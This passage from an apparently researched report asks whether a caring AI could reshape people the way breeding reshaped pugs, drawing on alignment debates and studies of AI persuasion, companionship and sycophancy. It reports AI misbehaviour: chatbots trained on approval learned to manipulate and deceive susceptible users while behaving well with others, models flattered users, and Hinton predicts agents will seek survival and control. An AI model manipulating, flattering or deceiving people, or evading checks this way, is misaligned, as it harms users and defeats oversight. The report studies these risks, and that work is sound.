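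Other people can reduce the effect, because the full model includes a pull towards neighbours' values, with a standard strength of 0.05. If the neighbours have no such AI and keep the environment's values, the person moves only halfway to the AI's ideal. If they all have the same AI, their values shift too, so everyone moves two-thirds of the way.

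## Would an AI that cared about people leave them as they are?

An AI could end up with an ideal of what people should be like even if no designer gave it one. Training might produce some concern for people, mixed with many other wants. Researchers disagree about how likely this is and about what such an AI would do to the people it cared about.

### A slightly kind AI

Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In an online debate with Nate Soares in 2023, he argued that even a badly aligned AI might be slightly kind. He defined kindness as helping weaker creatures that already exist get what they want, and measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on this. He thought people care a little about cows getting what the cows want, and that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources protecting the wishes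 of weaker creatures.

An AI could use nearly all of the Sun's output for its own projects and still leave people a habitable planet, because a billionth of that output is about twice the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

Christiano's main evidence is that people, the only highly intelligent creatures anyone has observed, show some kindness. A little kindness also takes so few resources that competition would hardly select against it. AI systems learn to imitate people, and developers reward them for treating people well. He thought Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90% sure that an AI would use less than a trillionth of its resources on kindness, and he saw no good grounds for such confidence. Even so, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

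Others have since argued that fierce competition between AI systems would gradually eliminate even a small commitment of resources to people. People also spend far more on meat, eggs and cheese than on protecting farm animals, so stronger wants can easily outweigh a little kindness.

Soares doubted that people are kind in Christiano's sense. He thought that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would rather teach the aliens the meaning of friendship than just give them what they wanted. He might pay five dollars to satisfy the wishes of every fish, but not if the same money could turn the fish into creatures that understood friendship. In this report's terms, he was describing a carer with a model of flourishing.

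He also thought that "what they want" leaves too much open. An AI that tried to satisfy a baby's wishes would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Teenagers might make their current philosophy permanent if they could.

Christiano answered that if the creatures disliked the help, most people would try something else. Nobody needs a theory of ideal preferences to notice that someone doesn't want to die. Soares replied that he meant a more gradual change. Because the creatures' preferences weren't very consistent, they would approve of each step but end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

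That is roughly what happened to the imaginary woman in the choir. Christiano's answer addresses the worry about a carer whose help people hate, but it is much weaker when people welcome each change as it comes. Still, another participant pointed out that if you are afraid of ruining the aliens, you can leave them alone. By the end, Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a badly aligned AI might keep and warp people instead of killing them, though he was talking about a chance of perhaps one in a thousand or more.

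Oliver Habryka, who joined the debate, expected kindness to fail under strong optimisation. Optimising means searching for whatever scores best by some standard. A slightly wrong standard does little harm if the search covers only ordinary options, as when breeders who liked short faces had only ordinary puppies to choose from. An AI that could build a creature from scratch would have far more extreme options. Habryka suggested that it might come to care about an ideal person who fitted its concept of a human better than any living human does. He also doubted that ideas such as "existing", "agent" and "preference" would still make sense to a mind that understood the world much better. An AI that gave up the idea of preferences might see no need to satisfy them, just as people who stopped believing in sky gods saw no further need to provide for them.

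Others replied that an AI that started with any kindness would steer its own development away from results it found horrifying. That helps only if the AI can foresee those results. If its idea of kindness changed a little at a time, each version might approve of the next, and the AI would have the same problem as the people in its care.

### Editing people

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that even conservationists wouldn't keep nature exactly as it is if they could change anything they liked. They might get rid of mosquitoes that kill children. If they kept the insects whose larvae tunnel through living flesh, they might at least make the larvae anaesthetise their victims. Conservationists want other things besides preserving nature, and those affect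 how they would preserve it. An AI that wanted to preserve people would also want other things, so it would probably want to change them.

Yudkowsky and Soares give many examples of care that goes wrong. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might govern people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let them develop while nudging them towards whatever it found appealing. If it shared every human value except the love of novelty, it might give people the same perfect day over and over. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and expect that an AI built with present methods wouldn't care about people even this much.

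The comparison with conservation supports only part of their conclusion. People who want to eliminate agonising parasites want to spare the hosts. The nearest equivalent would be an AI that changed people who hurt others, by making them less cruel or, if it also cared about animals, less fond of meat. Some people would welcome this and others would be outraged. But concern for victims wouldn't give the AI a reason to change people's hobbies or sense of humour. It would need tastes or ideals about people themselves to want that. An AI could also ask people whether they agreed to a change, whereas conservationists can't ask mosquitoes. Whether it would care about the answer depends on the kind of concern it has.

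### Dogs and friends

Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI alignment, thinks people have at least two kinds of concern for others. Many people love dogs but would still like them to be more obedient, prettier, less aggressive or less messy. With unlimited power, they might make a creature that had everything they liked about dogs but was hardly a dog. Most people wouldn't do this to a friend, even one they wished were more punctual.

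Ruthenis explains the difference by history. People's ideas about how to care for each other improved over thousands of years because the victims of bad care pushed back, and often had the power to make their carers give way. Dogs never had the power to push back. Without that improvement, someone from the Stone Age or the Middle Ages who gained godlike power would probably have made their loved ones miserable. Ruthenis expects training to correct AI much less than people have corrected each other, and concludes that an AI would care about people as people care about animals or cultures.

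The pug fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that people care less about dogs than about friends. Babies are harder for Ruthenis to explain. They can't force their parents to do anything, yet most parents wouldn't want to rebuild them. Perhaps parents learned that restraint from grown-up children, neighbours and courts.

The contrast between dogs and friends is also weaker than it seems. Many owners wouldn't change anything about their own dog. Breeders changed dogs that didn't exist yet, and people might feel much less reluctant to change their friends' great-grandchildren than their friends. An AI could be an excellent friend to everyone alive and still have firm views about what the next generation should be like.

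Ruthenis may also underestimate what an AI can learn second-hand. Nobody alive today took part in most of the struggles through which people learned how to treat each other. People learn the results from parents, laws and books, and AI systems learn from many of the same books. An AI could form an accurate idea of friendship this way, although it could do so without caring about anyone.

### Niceness and meddling

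In an essay from the same series as the one on Lewis, Carlsmith says niceness involves responding directly to what other agents want. A friend has this responsiveness, and a dog lover may lack it. Suppose you woke up among aliens and had the power to kill them all. If you are nice, the fact that they don't want to die is already a reason to spare them, even if you would prefer to use their planet for something else. A carer that has only a model of flourishing lacks this reason. It may study people's wishes as evidence of how well their lives are going, but it gives the wishes no weight of their own.

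Niceness doesn't require giving everyone whatever they want. Carlsmith rejects the view that satisfying preferences is all that matters, partly because some people are sadists. He also relies on boundaries, which make certain things a person's own business. He imagines a law-abiding group of people who love paper clips and fill their garages with them, and a man named Jim who watches trashy television but would get more pleasure from Mozart. On the liberal view Carlsmith defends, the garages and the television are nobody else's concern. He calls wishes about what others do within their own sphere "meddling preferences". A carer's model of flourishing becomes a meddling preference when the carer imposes it on an adult who hasn't asked for it.

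This is one answer to the argument about editing. A nice AI might stop Jim from torturing animals, because Carlsmith accepts that preventing serious harm to others can justify crossing a boundary, but it wouldn't remove his taste for bad television. However, Carlsmith is describing how people should treat those with different values, including AI systems. He doesn't predict that AI will treat people the same way.

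His account also protects some people better than others. Future generations have no preferences yet for an AI to respond to. People whose preferences the AI is shaping already have some, but these may soon agree with the AI's. Boundaries help these people more, since secretly steering someone can be an intrusion even if she is later glad of it.

An agent can influence people openly without crossing any of their boundaries. In Carlsmith's story, the paper-clip lovers work hard, break no rules and come to dominate the economy and public opinion. If they then turned nearly all the universe's resources into paper clips, he thinks that would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different sort of problem from an invasion. Similarly, an AI that did nothing but answer questions honestly could end up with more influence over people's values than any teacher has ever had.

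### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to build care into AI. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that smart AI agents would soon develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that a baby and its mother were the only model Hinton knew of for a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He therefore proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he says in Rogelberg's *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (2026).

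He doesn't think present systems are like this. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that these systems' main concern is achieving whatever goal people give them, not people's well-being.

Even if the proposal worked, it would not prevent reshaping, which is a large part of what mothers do. A baby can get its mother out of bed, as a dog can its owner, but the baby cannot choose which language it will speak or what it will learn to be ashamed of. It has much more control over her attention than over her plans for it. Babies eventually grow up and can argue with their mothers or move away, but people might never catch up with a superintelligent AI.

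Boran's *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (2026) quotes Hinton as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". Being unable to fire an AI mother would be a serious drawback for someone whose AI mother was wrong about what was good for them.

Hinton expects most caring AIs to keep their maternal instinct, because they won't want people to die. An AI that cares about people can predict that it would treat them worse if it stopped caring, which gives it a reason not to stop. But an AI with a bad model of flourishing would have the same kind of reason to keep that model. If it valued calmness in people for its own sake, for example, it could predict that they would be less calm if it gave up that value.

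In October 2026, Hinton himself questioned whether a system able to change its own code could stay protective of people, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

Boran calls the proposal sexist because it treats care and self-sacrifice as naturally female. She also thinks it distracts from the few privileged people who build AI and the interests they serve. She cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. This makes human mothers weak evidence that an AI would have a lasting disposition to protect people, though it doesn't rule one out.

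Futurism's *Mommy Issues* questions whether a maternal instinct exists. It also mentions Hinton's remark that mothers look after their children partly because of social pressure. Relatives, neighbours and social workers notice how a mother treats her baby, and some can step in. The remark supports Ruthenis's argument, because an AI much more capable than everyone around it might face no such pressure.

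Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision and a longtime friend of Hinton's, wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity* quotes her as saying that no one should be asked, or choose, to let go of their dignity. So on Li's view, people who gladly handed their decisions to an AI mother would still have lost something. Many people would agree, but someone has to decide what dignity requires, and a powerful AI carer could decide that for itself.

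### An attempt to build it

When asked in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun, Hinton replied, "Not really." *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes a small working version, in which a "mother" network teaches a "child" network to look after other people and then leaves.

The child lives in a simple simulated world where Anna and Béla sometimes ask for water. In the basic version, a request arrives with probability 0.5 at each step, and the child must answer it within two steps. The water may be poisoned. The child can give someone water, replace the water, or earn a reward by doing its own task.

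Each outcome for the people has a fixed score: 1 if nobody comes to harm, 0.2 if a request goes unanswered, and 0 if anyone drinks poison. The child learns to score each action by the worst harm it might lead to, assuming the child acts as well as it can afterwards. A veto then blocks any action that scores below 0.5, unless all of them do. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the child does its own task first, nobody is harmed immediately, but too little time is left to replace the water and serve it, so the veto allows only replacing the water at once.

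Balogh shows that giving care a weight would not be enough. To simplify, suppose the child multiplied its reward for each action by the action's grade and ignored later steps. Serving clean water earns 3 points of thanks, so it would score 3 × 1 = 3. If the child's own task earned 20 points, ignoring the request would score 20 × 0.2 = 4, and Anna would go thirsty. The veto prevents this however large the reward becomes.

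In an experiment with water and speech, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes and completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word. The guarantee depends on several conditions, including that the model of what each action leads to is correct and that later learning cannot change the veto. Balogh has not shown in general that the child would keep the veto if it could remove it. A separate proof shows that a learner whose objective and inputs ignore what happens to others will learn the same behaviour whatever counts as harm, so care has to come from outside the learner's own objective.

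Nothing the child does in the experiment can change what Anna and Béla want, so the experiment leaves out the harm that matters most here. Suppose the child had an action that made Anna stop asking for water. Balogh's list counts only unanswered requests as harm, not the absence of requests, so the child could get a perfect record by making people stop asking for anything. Designers could forbid actions that reduce the number of requests, but that would also stop the child from teaching Anna to fetch her own water.

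### Help that weakens people

An AI could also change people just by being very helpful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned of "enfeeblement", in which people let machines run civilisation and gradually forget how to do it themselves. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks people could lose their ability to care about things, and that this would be a greater loss than losing knowledge.

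Rousse treats caring as a set of skills that people keep only by practising them. These skills include being struck by something you weren't looking for, putting a vague worry into words, committing yourself without knowing the outcome, and making and keeping promises. If the woman in the choir had let an AI write her side of the arguments with her brother, the letters might have been better than hers, but she might never have worked out what she thought.

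Rousse's argument is philosophical, without measurements to support it. Dogs aren't good evidence for it either, since even free-ranging dogs, which have no owner to help them, give up on hard tasks sooner than wolves do.

Rousse wants designers to move from catering, which gives people what they ask for, to caring, which helps them keep these skills. Following the writer Brian Christian, Rousse accepts that a carer often has to act against what someone wants in the moment for the sake of their higher purposes. This is also a model of flourishing, and an AI that followed it would sometimes refuse to help. A man who hates planning holidays, for example, may not want an AI to give him practice at it. Rousse adds that ethical care must respect autonomy and avoid domination, but says much more work is needed on this.

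If Rousse is right, an AI that gives people everything they ask for may weaken them, while one that tries to keep them strong has to decide what counts as strength. Neither would leave people exactly as they are. Any carer that talks to someone every day will change them a little, as friends do. For the comparison with pets, the important question is whether these changes could harm people as badly as breeding harmed pugs.

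### Where people differ from dogs

Unlike a pug, a person can tell a carer that a treatment hurts or that she was happier before. She can also refuse advice, use a different system, go to court, or join with others to demand a change.

AI systems also learn from what dependents have written. Dog breeders could never read a dog's account of its life, but an AI can read memoirs by former boarding school pupils, arguments for patients' rights, and *Brave New World*. It should therefore find it much easier than a breeder to understand why people might not want a kind stranger to redesign them. But an AI could also learn the excuses of officials who thought they were saving Native children, since it can read their speeches too.

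These protections are weaker if the AI influences what people want. A pug still pants even if its owner misreads the panting, but an AI that made people more contented could prevent some complaints from arising, and the lack of complaints would look like success. If the AI also became people's main source of information, they might not know what to complain about.

An AI could also change people faster than breeders change animals, because conversation can influence people who are already alive, and a company can change a widely used AI for millions of people at once. One advantage of this speed is that people whom an AI had changed over five years might remember what they used to be like, whereas nobody who bought a pug in 2020 could remember the longer-faced pugs of the nineteenth century.

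### Which mechanisms carry over

The gradual build-up of small changes carries over most easily from companion animals to people who depend on AI. It requires only that an AI influence people for a long time, and that they and the AI judge each change against the last. The AI doesn't need tastes of its own or a wish to control anyone.

If an AI learned what is normal for people from people it had already influenced, it would repeat the mistake of pug owners who compare pugs only with other pugs. It could avoid this more easily than the owners, because it could keep detailed records of what earlier people were like and wanted. But it would have to see a reason to compare people with those records, and not every difference would be a problem, since people do sometimes change for the better.

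Most owners worried about their own dog and gave little thought to the breed. Something similar could happen to people if everyone had an AI assistant that considered only its own user. Each assistant might have a good reason to suggest a quiet evening, or an embryo likely to become a more placid person, but none would be responsible for the combined effect on the population.

The comparison with people's taste for baby-like faces in pets applies only if an AI prefers some kinds of people to others, whether or not it finds them cute. In the formal models, an AI that scores well when people are satisfied can gain by making them easier to please. Training that rewarded satisfaction might therefore lead an AI to prefer undemanding people, much as a breeder prefers flat-faced animals. This might not happen if training rewarded something else or stopped the AI from planning to change people.

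There is less reason to expect an AI to explain away illness the way attached owners did. Owners may do this to spare their own feelings, and nobody knows whether an AI would have a similar motive. An AI might still learn the habit from human writing, or learn to describe its own work favourably because people reward good news.

The division between breeders and owners is the part of the comparison that applies least well to AI. Most people who loved pugs never chose which dogs to breed, but a single AI that advised families on embryos and helped raise the children would be responsible for both the selection and the care. The division could return if different companies' systems did the two jobs. The system that helped raise the children might then be devoted to them but have no influence over the system that helped choose them.

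## How far can AI change people now?

In the earlier example, an AI spent fifteen years turning a choir singer into a woman who preferred quiet evenings. People have not used chatbots for that long, so nobody knows whether one could do this. Researchers have measured how far a conversation with AI moves an opinion, how a few weeks with a friendly or flattering chatbot affect people's feelings about each other, and how people use AI in everyday life.

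### Opinions

In written conversation, AI now persuades people better than expert human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

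The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

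Most of the change wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which tested the older model GPT-4o, found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

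AI can also move people towards false beliefs, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Like Bob, these participants could recover, because later corrections reversed the rise. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

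### Slow and hidden persuasion

These were open arguments about a single subject, whereas the AI in the choir example worked slowly and never announced what it was doing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to the choir example in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

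Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Gradual reshaping depends largely on whether such small changes add up. Fifteen years contain about 98 eight-week periods. If each period added 0.034 standard deviations and nothing faded, the total would be 3.3, enough to move someone from the middle of the range of opinion to its edge. If 60% of the accumulated change faded in each period, roughly the share of GPT-4o's effect that disappeared in a month, the total could never exceed 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations. The fading in the other experiments makes the smaller figure more plausible, but eight weeks is too short to settle the question.

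The result is reassuring about politics. Tomašev and colleagues had to assume how strongly an AI assistant influences its user's values, and for this one policy the measured influence was weak. The result is less reassuring about the woman in the choir, because her AI encouraged a tiredness she already felt and could do so on any evening, while the chatbot in the experiment opposed people's existing views and did so only when the subject came up. Each rehearsal she missed probably also made the next one easier to miss, so the habit could have lasted even if the AI had stopped encouraging it.

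Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) argues that there is no evidence of AI's persuasive power outside experiments, although every political campaign and intelligence agency could use it. One likely reason is that people outside a paid study rarely spend fifteen minutes letting someone try to change their mind. An assistant that people consult every day would not have this problem, because they already want to talk to it.

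### Companions

About a third of British adults in a 2025 survey had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. The survey was part of Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, which also tested how such use affects people. The researchers adjusted a chatbot's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. The most relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, while the least relationship-seeking were formal. The researchers had 2,028 people each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

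On the first day, people found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was 4 points. But people's sadness at the end of conversations, a sign of attachment, grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warm chatbots, even as people felt less understood. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the early stages of dependence, when someone wants a thing more while enjoying it less. Moderately warm chatbots produced the most attachment, and very warm ones put people off.

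Four weeks of talking to the chatbots did not measurably improve people's psychological or social health, whereas a dog's attachment to its owner at least brings it food and protection. However, sadness increased mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access, and the warm and cold versions differed by only about 6 points on average.

Smaller trials have found little effect on loneliness. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either talk daily to Replika, an artificial-friend app, or play word games. After 21 days, the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness or in their relationships with other people, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). In a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, described in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*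 (2026), the type of chatbot people received made no significant difference either, but those who chose to use it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it.

That last finding does not show that chatbots make people lonely, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Following the same people for longer helps a little in telling these explanations apart. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But among those who kept using chatbots, how intensely they used them at the start did not predict their well-being a year later. The study also lost almost two-thirds of its participants, and those who left may have fared differently.

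### Flattery

AI systems often agree with people too readily or praise them too much, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had voted that all of these writers were in the wrong. On average, the models told 51% of them that they were not at fault.

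The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

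That was the effect of one conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. One group talked to a flattering chatbot, one to a neutral chatbot, one to a chatbot that challenged them, and one had no chatbot. The conversations were about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where too much agreement could do harm.

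By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They spent just as much time with others as people with the neutral chatbot did, but were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The statistical analysis suggests they were less satisfied because the chatbot came closer to making them feel as understood as other people did. They seem to have compared their friends with something that always agreed with them, and found ordinary friendship slightly worse.

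The differences are small, and a neutral chatbot may also affect people. Even so, the flattering chatbot changed how participants felt about their friends without arguing against those friends. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They mostly said it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

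### Everyday conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has looked for harmful influence in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. An AI model read and classified them so that researchers didn't have to see users' private messages. When people classified a sample, the model's rating was within one level of theirs more than 95% of the time.

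The researchers call a person disempowered if their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| What the AI might distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential |
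|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or invents information |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks the AI to decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
| Actions | The user regularly hands over some important decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

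A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, making it the most common severe risk. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

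In many of the worrying conversations, the user mostly led the AI. People asked it whether their partner was manipulative, or asked exactly what to write to someone they were dating and sent its answer word for word. A few later told the AI they regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that someone had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048%. Sharma and colleagues think the true figures are higher, since people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

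Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when people had acted on the AI's words and regretted it. Low ratings can therefore reveal harm, but only if the user has noticed it.

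The study would probably have missed the case of the woman in the choir. It rated each conversation separately, and none of hers would have seemed alarming. A conversation in which an AI suggests a quiet evening to a tired person would score "none" or "mild", even if the AI had made the same suggestion many times before.

### What approval teaches an AI

In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested whether real language models would learn to influence people to get a better score, as the AI in the formal models did. They trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, and the chatbots learned to manipulate and deceive the users who were susceptible. One told a simulated user recovering from addiction to take a little methamphetamine to get through his week. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone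 else, so a check on average behaviour could easily have missed the problem.

Those users were simulated, and the training rewarded their approval directly. Companies combine several kinds of training, which may limit the damage or hide it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model noticeably flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the part of the training that limited flattery.

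Sharma and colleagues examined a preference model, a system that predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies the scores used in training. They wrote 360 prompts meant to get an AI to take over a user's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose among them. The share of chosen answers that were disempowering did not change much as the number of options grew. The preference model had been trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it did not strongly favour disempowering ones, as raw user ratings might, but it did not reliably reject them either.

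Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests why short-term approval is a poor guide to a chatbot's longer-term effects. An AI company that tested a warm chatbot for one day would have seen most of its appeal but little of the attachment that followed. Breeders face a similar problem when buyers choose an eight-week-old puppy by its face, long before anyone can tell how well it will breathe at five years old.

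### An AI with its own idea of a good life

None of these experiments tested a carer with an idea of what it means for a person to flourish. The researchers told their chatbots to argue for a policy, seek a relationship or agree with the user. Commercial chatbots learn partly from what users like. Most of the trials measured opinions, moods or feelings about other people, rather than whether someone came to want a different kind of life. Few studies have followed people for as long as a year, and a change in values could take longer to appear or last longer than a change in opinion.

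The AI that argued against conspiracy theories was probably the closest thing to a carer with a standard. It tried to make people's beliefs more accurate, and it succeeded. But people who talked to it rated their AI as less informative and collaborative, and reported less trust in AI, than people whose AI promoted the theories. Similarly, most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment did not choose the chatbot that challenged them. An AI that tried to improve people might therefore lose them to one that only tried to please them, as long as they were free to choose.

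That freedom limits what a carer can do to people against their wishes. It protects them less if the carer's ideal is a contented, untroubled life, because such an AI could pursue its ideal while pleasing its users.

### Could AI change human heredity?

Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, argued in a 2024 paper that AI could affect human evolution without anyone intending it. In a Live Science summary of the paper, *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, he compares this to the early history of dogs, when people drove off or killed the more aggressive wolves that came near them. AI could have a similar effect if it influenced who has children. Brooks suggests that people might evolve smaller brains because computers remember things for them, and that smaller brains would make births safer. People might also become more solitary if artificial friends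 relieved their loneliness. He stresses that all this is speculative.

Selection could also make people less susceptible to artificial companions. This would happen if the people most easily absorbed by them had fewer children, perhaps because they stayed at home with a chatbot, and if that susceptibility were partly hereditary. Brooks mentions a greater ability to resist social media as one possible result. The effect would be the opposite of what happened with dogs, where people made friendly animals more common.

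Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model evolution on both sides. They start from Butler's suggestion that machines would be kind because they needed people. In their model, families of AI systems spread when they gain resources, and helping people uses some of those resources up. Now and then a failure strikes a whole family at once, and people then restore some of the systems, preferably the helpful ones. Helping people therefore works as insurance. If people offer nothing except this rescue, selection favours the following share of helpful behaviour:

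p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)k/(2s − 1)

If the result is below zero, selection favours no help at all, and if it is above one, all behaviour is helpful. Here p is the probability of a failure in each AI generation (one cycle of training and release), and c is the fraction of its resources that an AI gives up by helping. The variable s is how accurately people direct their rescue to helpful systems, where 0.5 is no better than chance, and k is the AI's capacity to restore itself divided by people's capacity to restore it.

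With p at 0.02 and c at 0.1, 20% of the AI's behaviour is helpful if its accuracy is perfect and it cannot repair itself. If accuracy falls to 0.95, the share falls to about 15%. If the AI can also repair itself a tenth as well as people can, the share falls to 4%, and if it can do so a fifth as well, the share falls to zero. So in this model, helpful behaviour can disappear while the AI is still quite dependent on people.

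In the model, people's willingness to check which AI systems are helpful and reward them also evolves. Checking takes effort but benefits everyone, so selection favours people who leave it to others. If checkers gain an extra benefit, the habit can survive, but only if enough people already have it. Losing this habit is a different danger from being bred by a carer to be placid, and the result depends on assumptions about how AI affects human numbers, an effect nobody has measured.

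Embryo screening is a more direct route. A couple using IVF can have several embryos tested and choose one by its polygenic score, a prediction of a trait from many small genetic effects. In standard deviations, the expected gain over choosing at random is approximately

E × √(R²/2)

where R² is the share of the trait's variation that the score predicts in the population. The 2 is there because embryos from the same parents have only about half of the population's genetic variance. E is how far the best of several random draws from a bell curve lies above the average: 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

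| Share of variation the score predicts | Gain from the best of 5 embryos | Gain from the best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.12 standard deviations | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 40% | 0.52 | 0.69 |

In 2019 Karavani and colleagues estimated that screening embryos would add about 2.5 centimetres of height or 2.5 IQ points on average. Height scores have since improved, and by 2022 they predicted about 40% of the variation among people of European ancestry. Choosing among five embryos with such a score would add a little over 3 centimetres. Personality scores are far weaker, so predicting 2% of the variation is more realistic for a trait such as placidity. The real gains may be smaller, because some scores partly reflect the families people grow up in, and that part doesn't help to choose between siblings.

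If every couple picked the most placid of five embryos, using a polygenic score that explains 2% of the variation in placidity, the average person would become 0.12 standard deviations more placid in a generation. At that rate, a shift of one standard deviation would take eight or nine generations, or 210 to 260 years. If only one child in a hundred came from a screened embryo, the average would shift by only about 0.001 standard deviations per generation.

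Dog breeders can work much faster. In the invented example of shrinking muzzles, each generation moved 0.4 standard deviations and took about two and a half years. At that pace, 80 dog generations fit into the 200 years in which most modern breeds arose. Eighty human generations, at 25 to 30 years each, would take 2,000 to 2,400 years. AI systems change faster than either, and Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 AI generations pass in one human generation.

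An AI that wanted people to be different would therefore have little reason to wait for genetic change. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, one open conversation moved opinion on a policy by 0.36 standard deviations, three times the shift in placidity that one generation of universal genetic screening with a weak score would produce. The conversation's effect probably faded within months, whereas children would inherit much of the effect of screening.

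## What could restrain a carer that is much stronger than its dependents?

An AI that wanted to change people could do it within their lifetimes, and if it meant well it might see no reason to stop. Other people would then have to stop it. Republican political philosophers hold that people need the power to stop a stronger party even if it never does anything wrong.

### Kind owners

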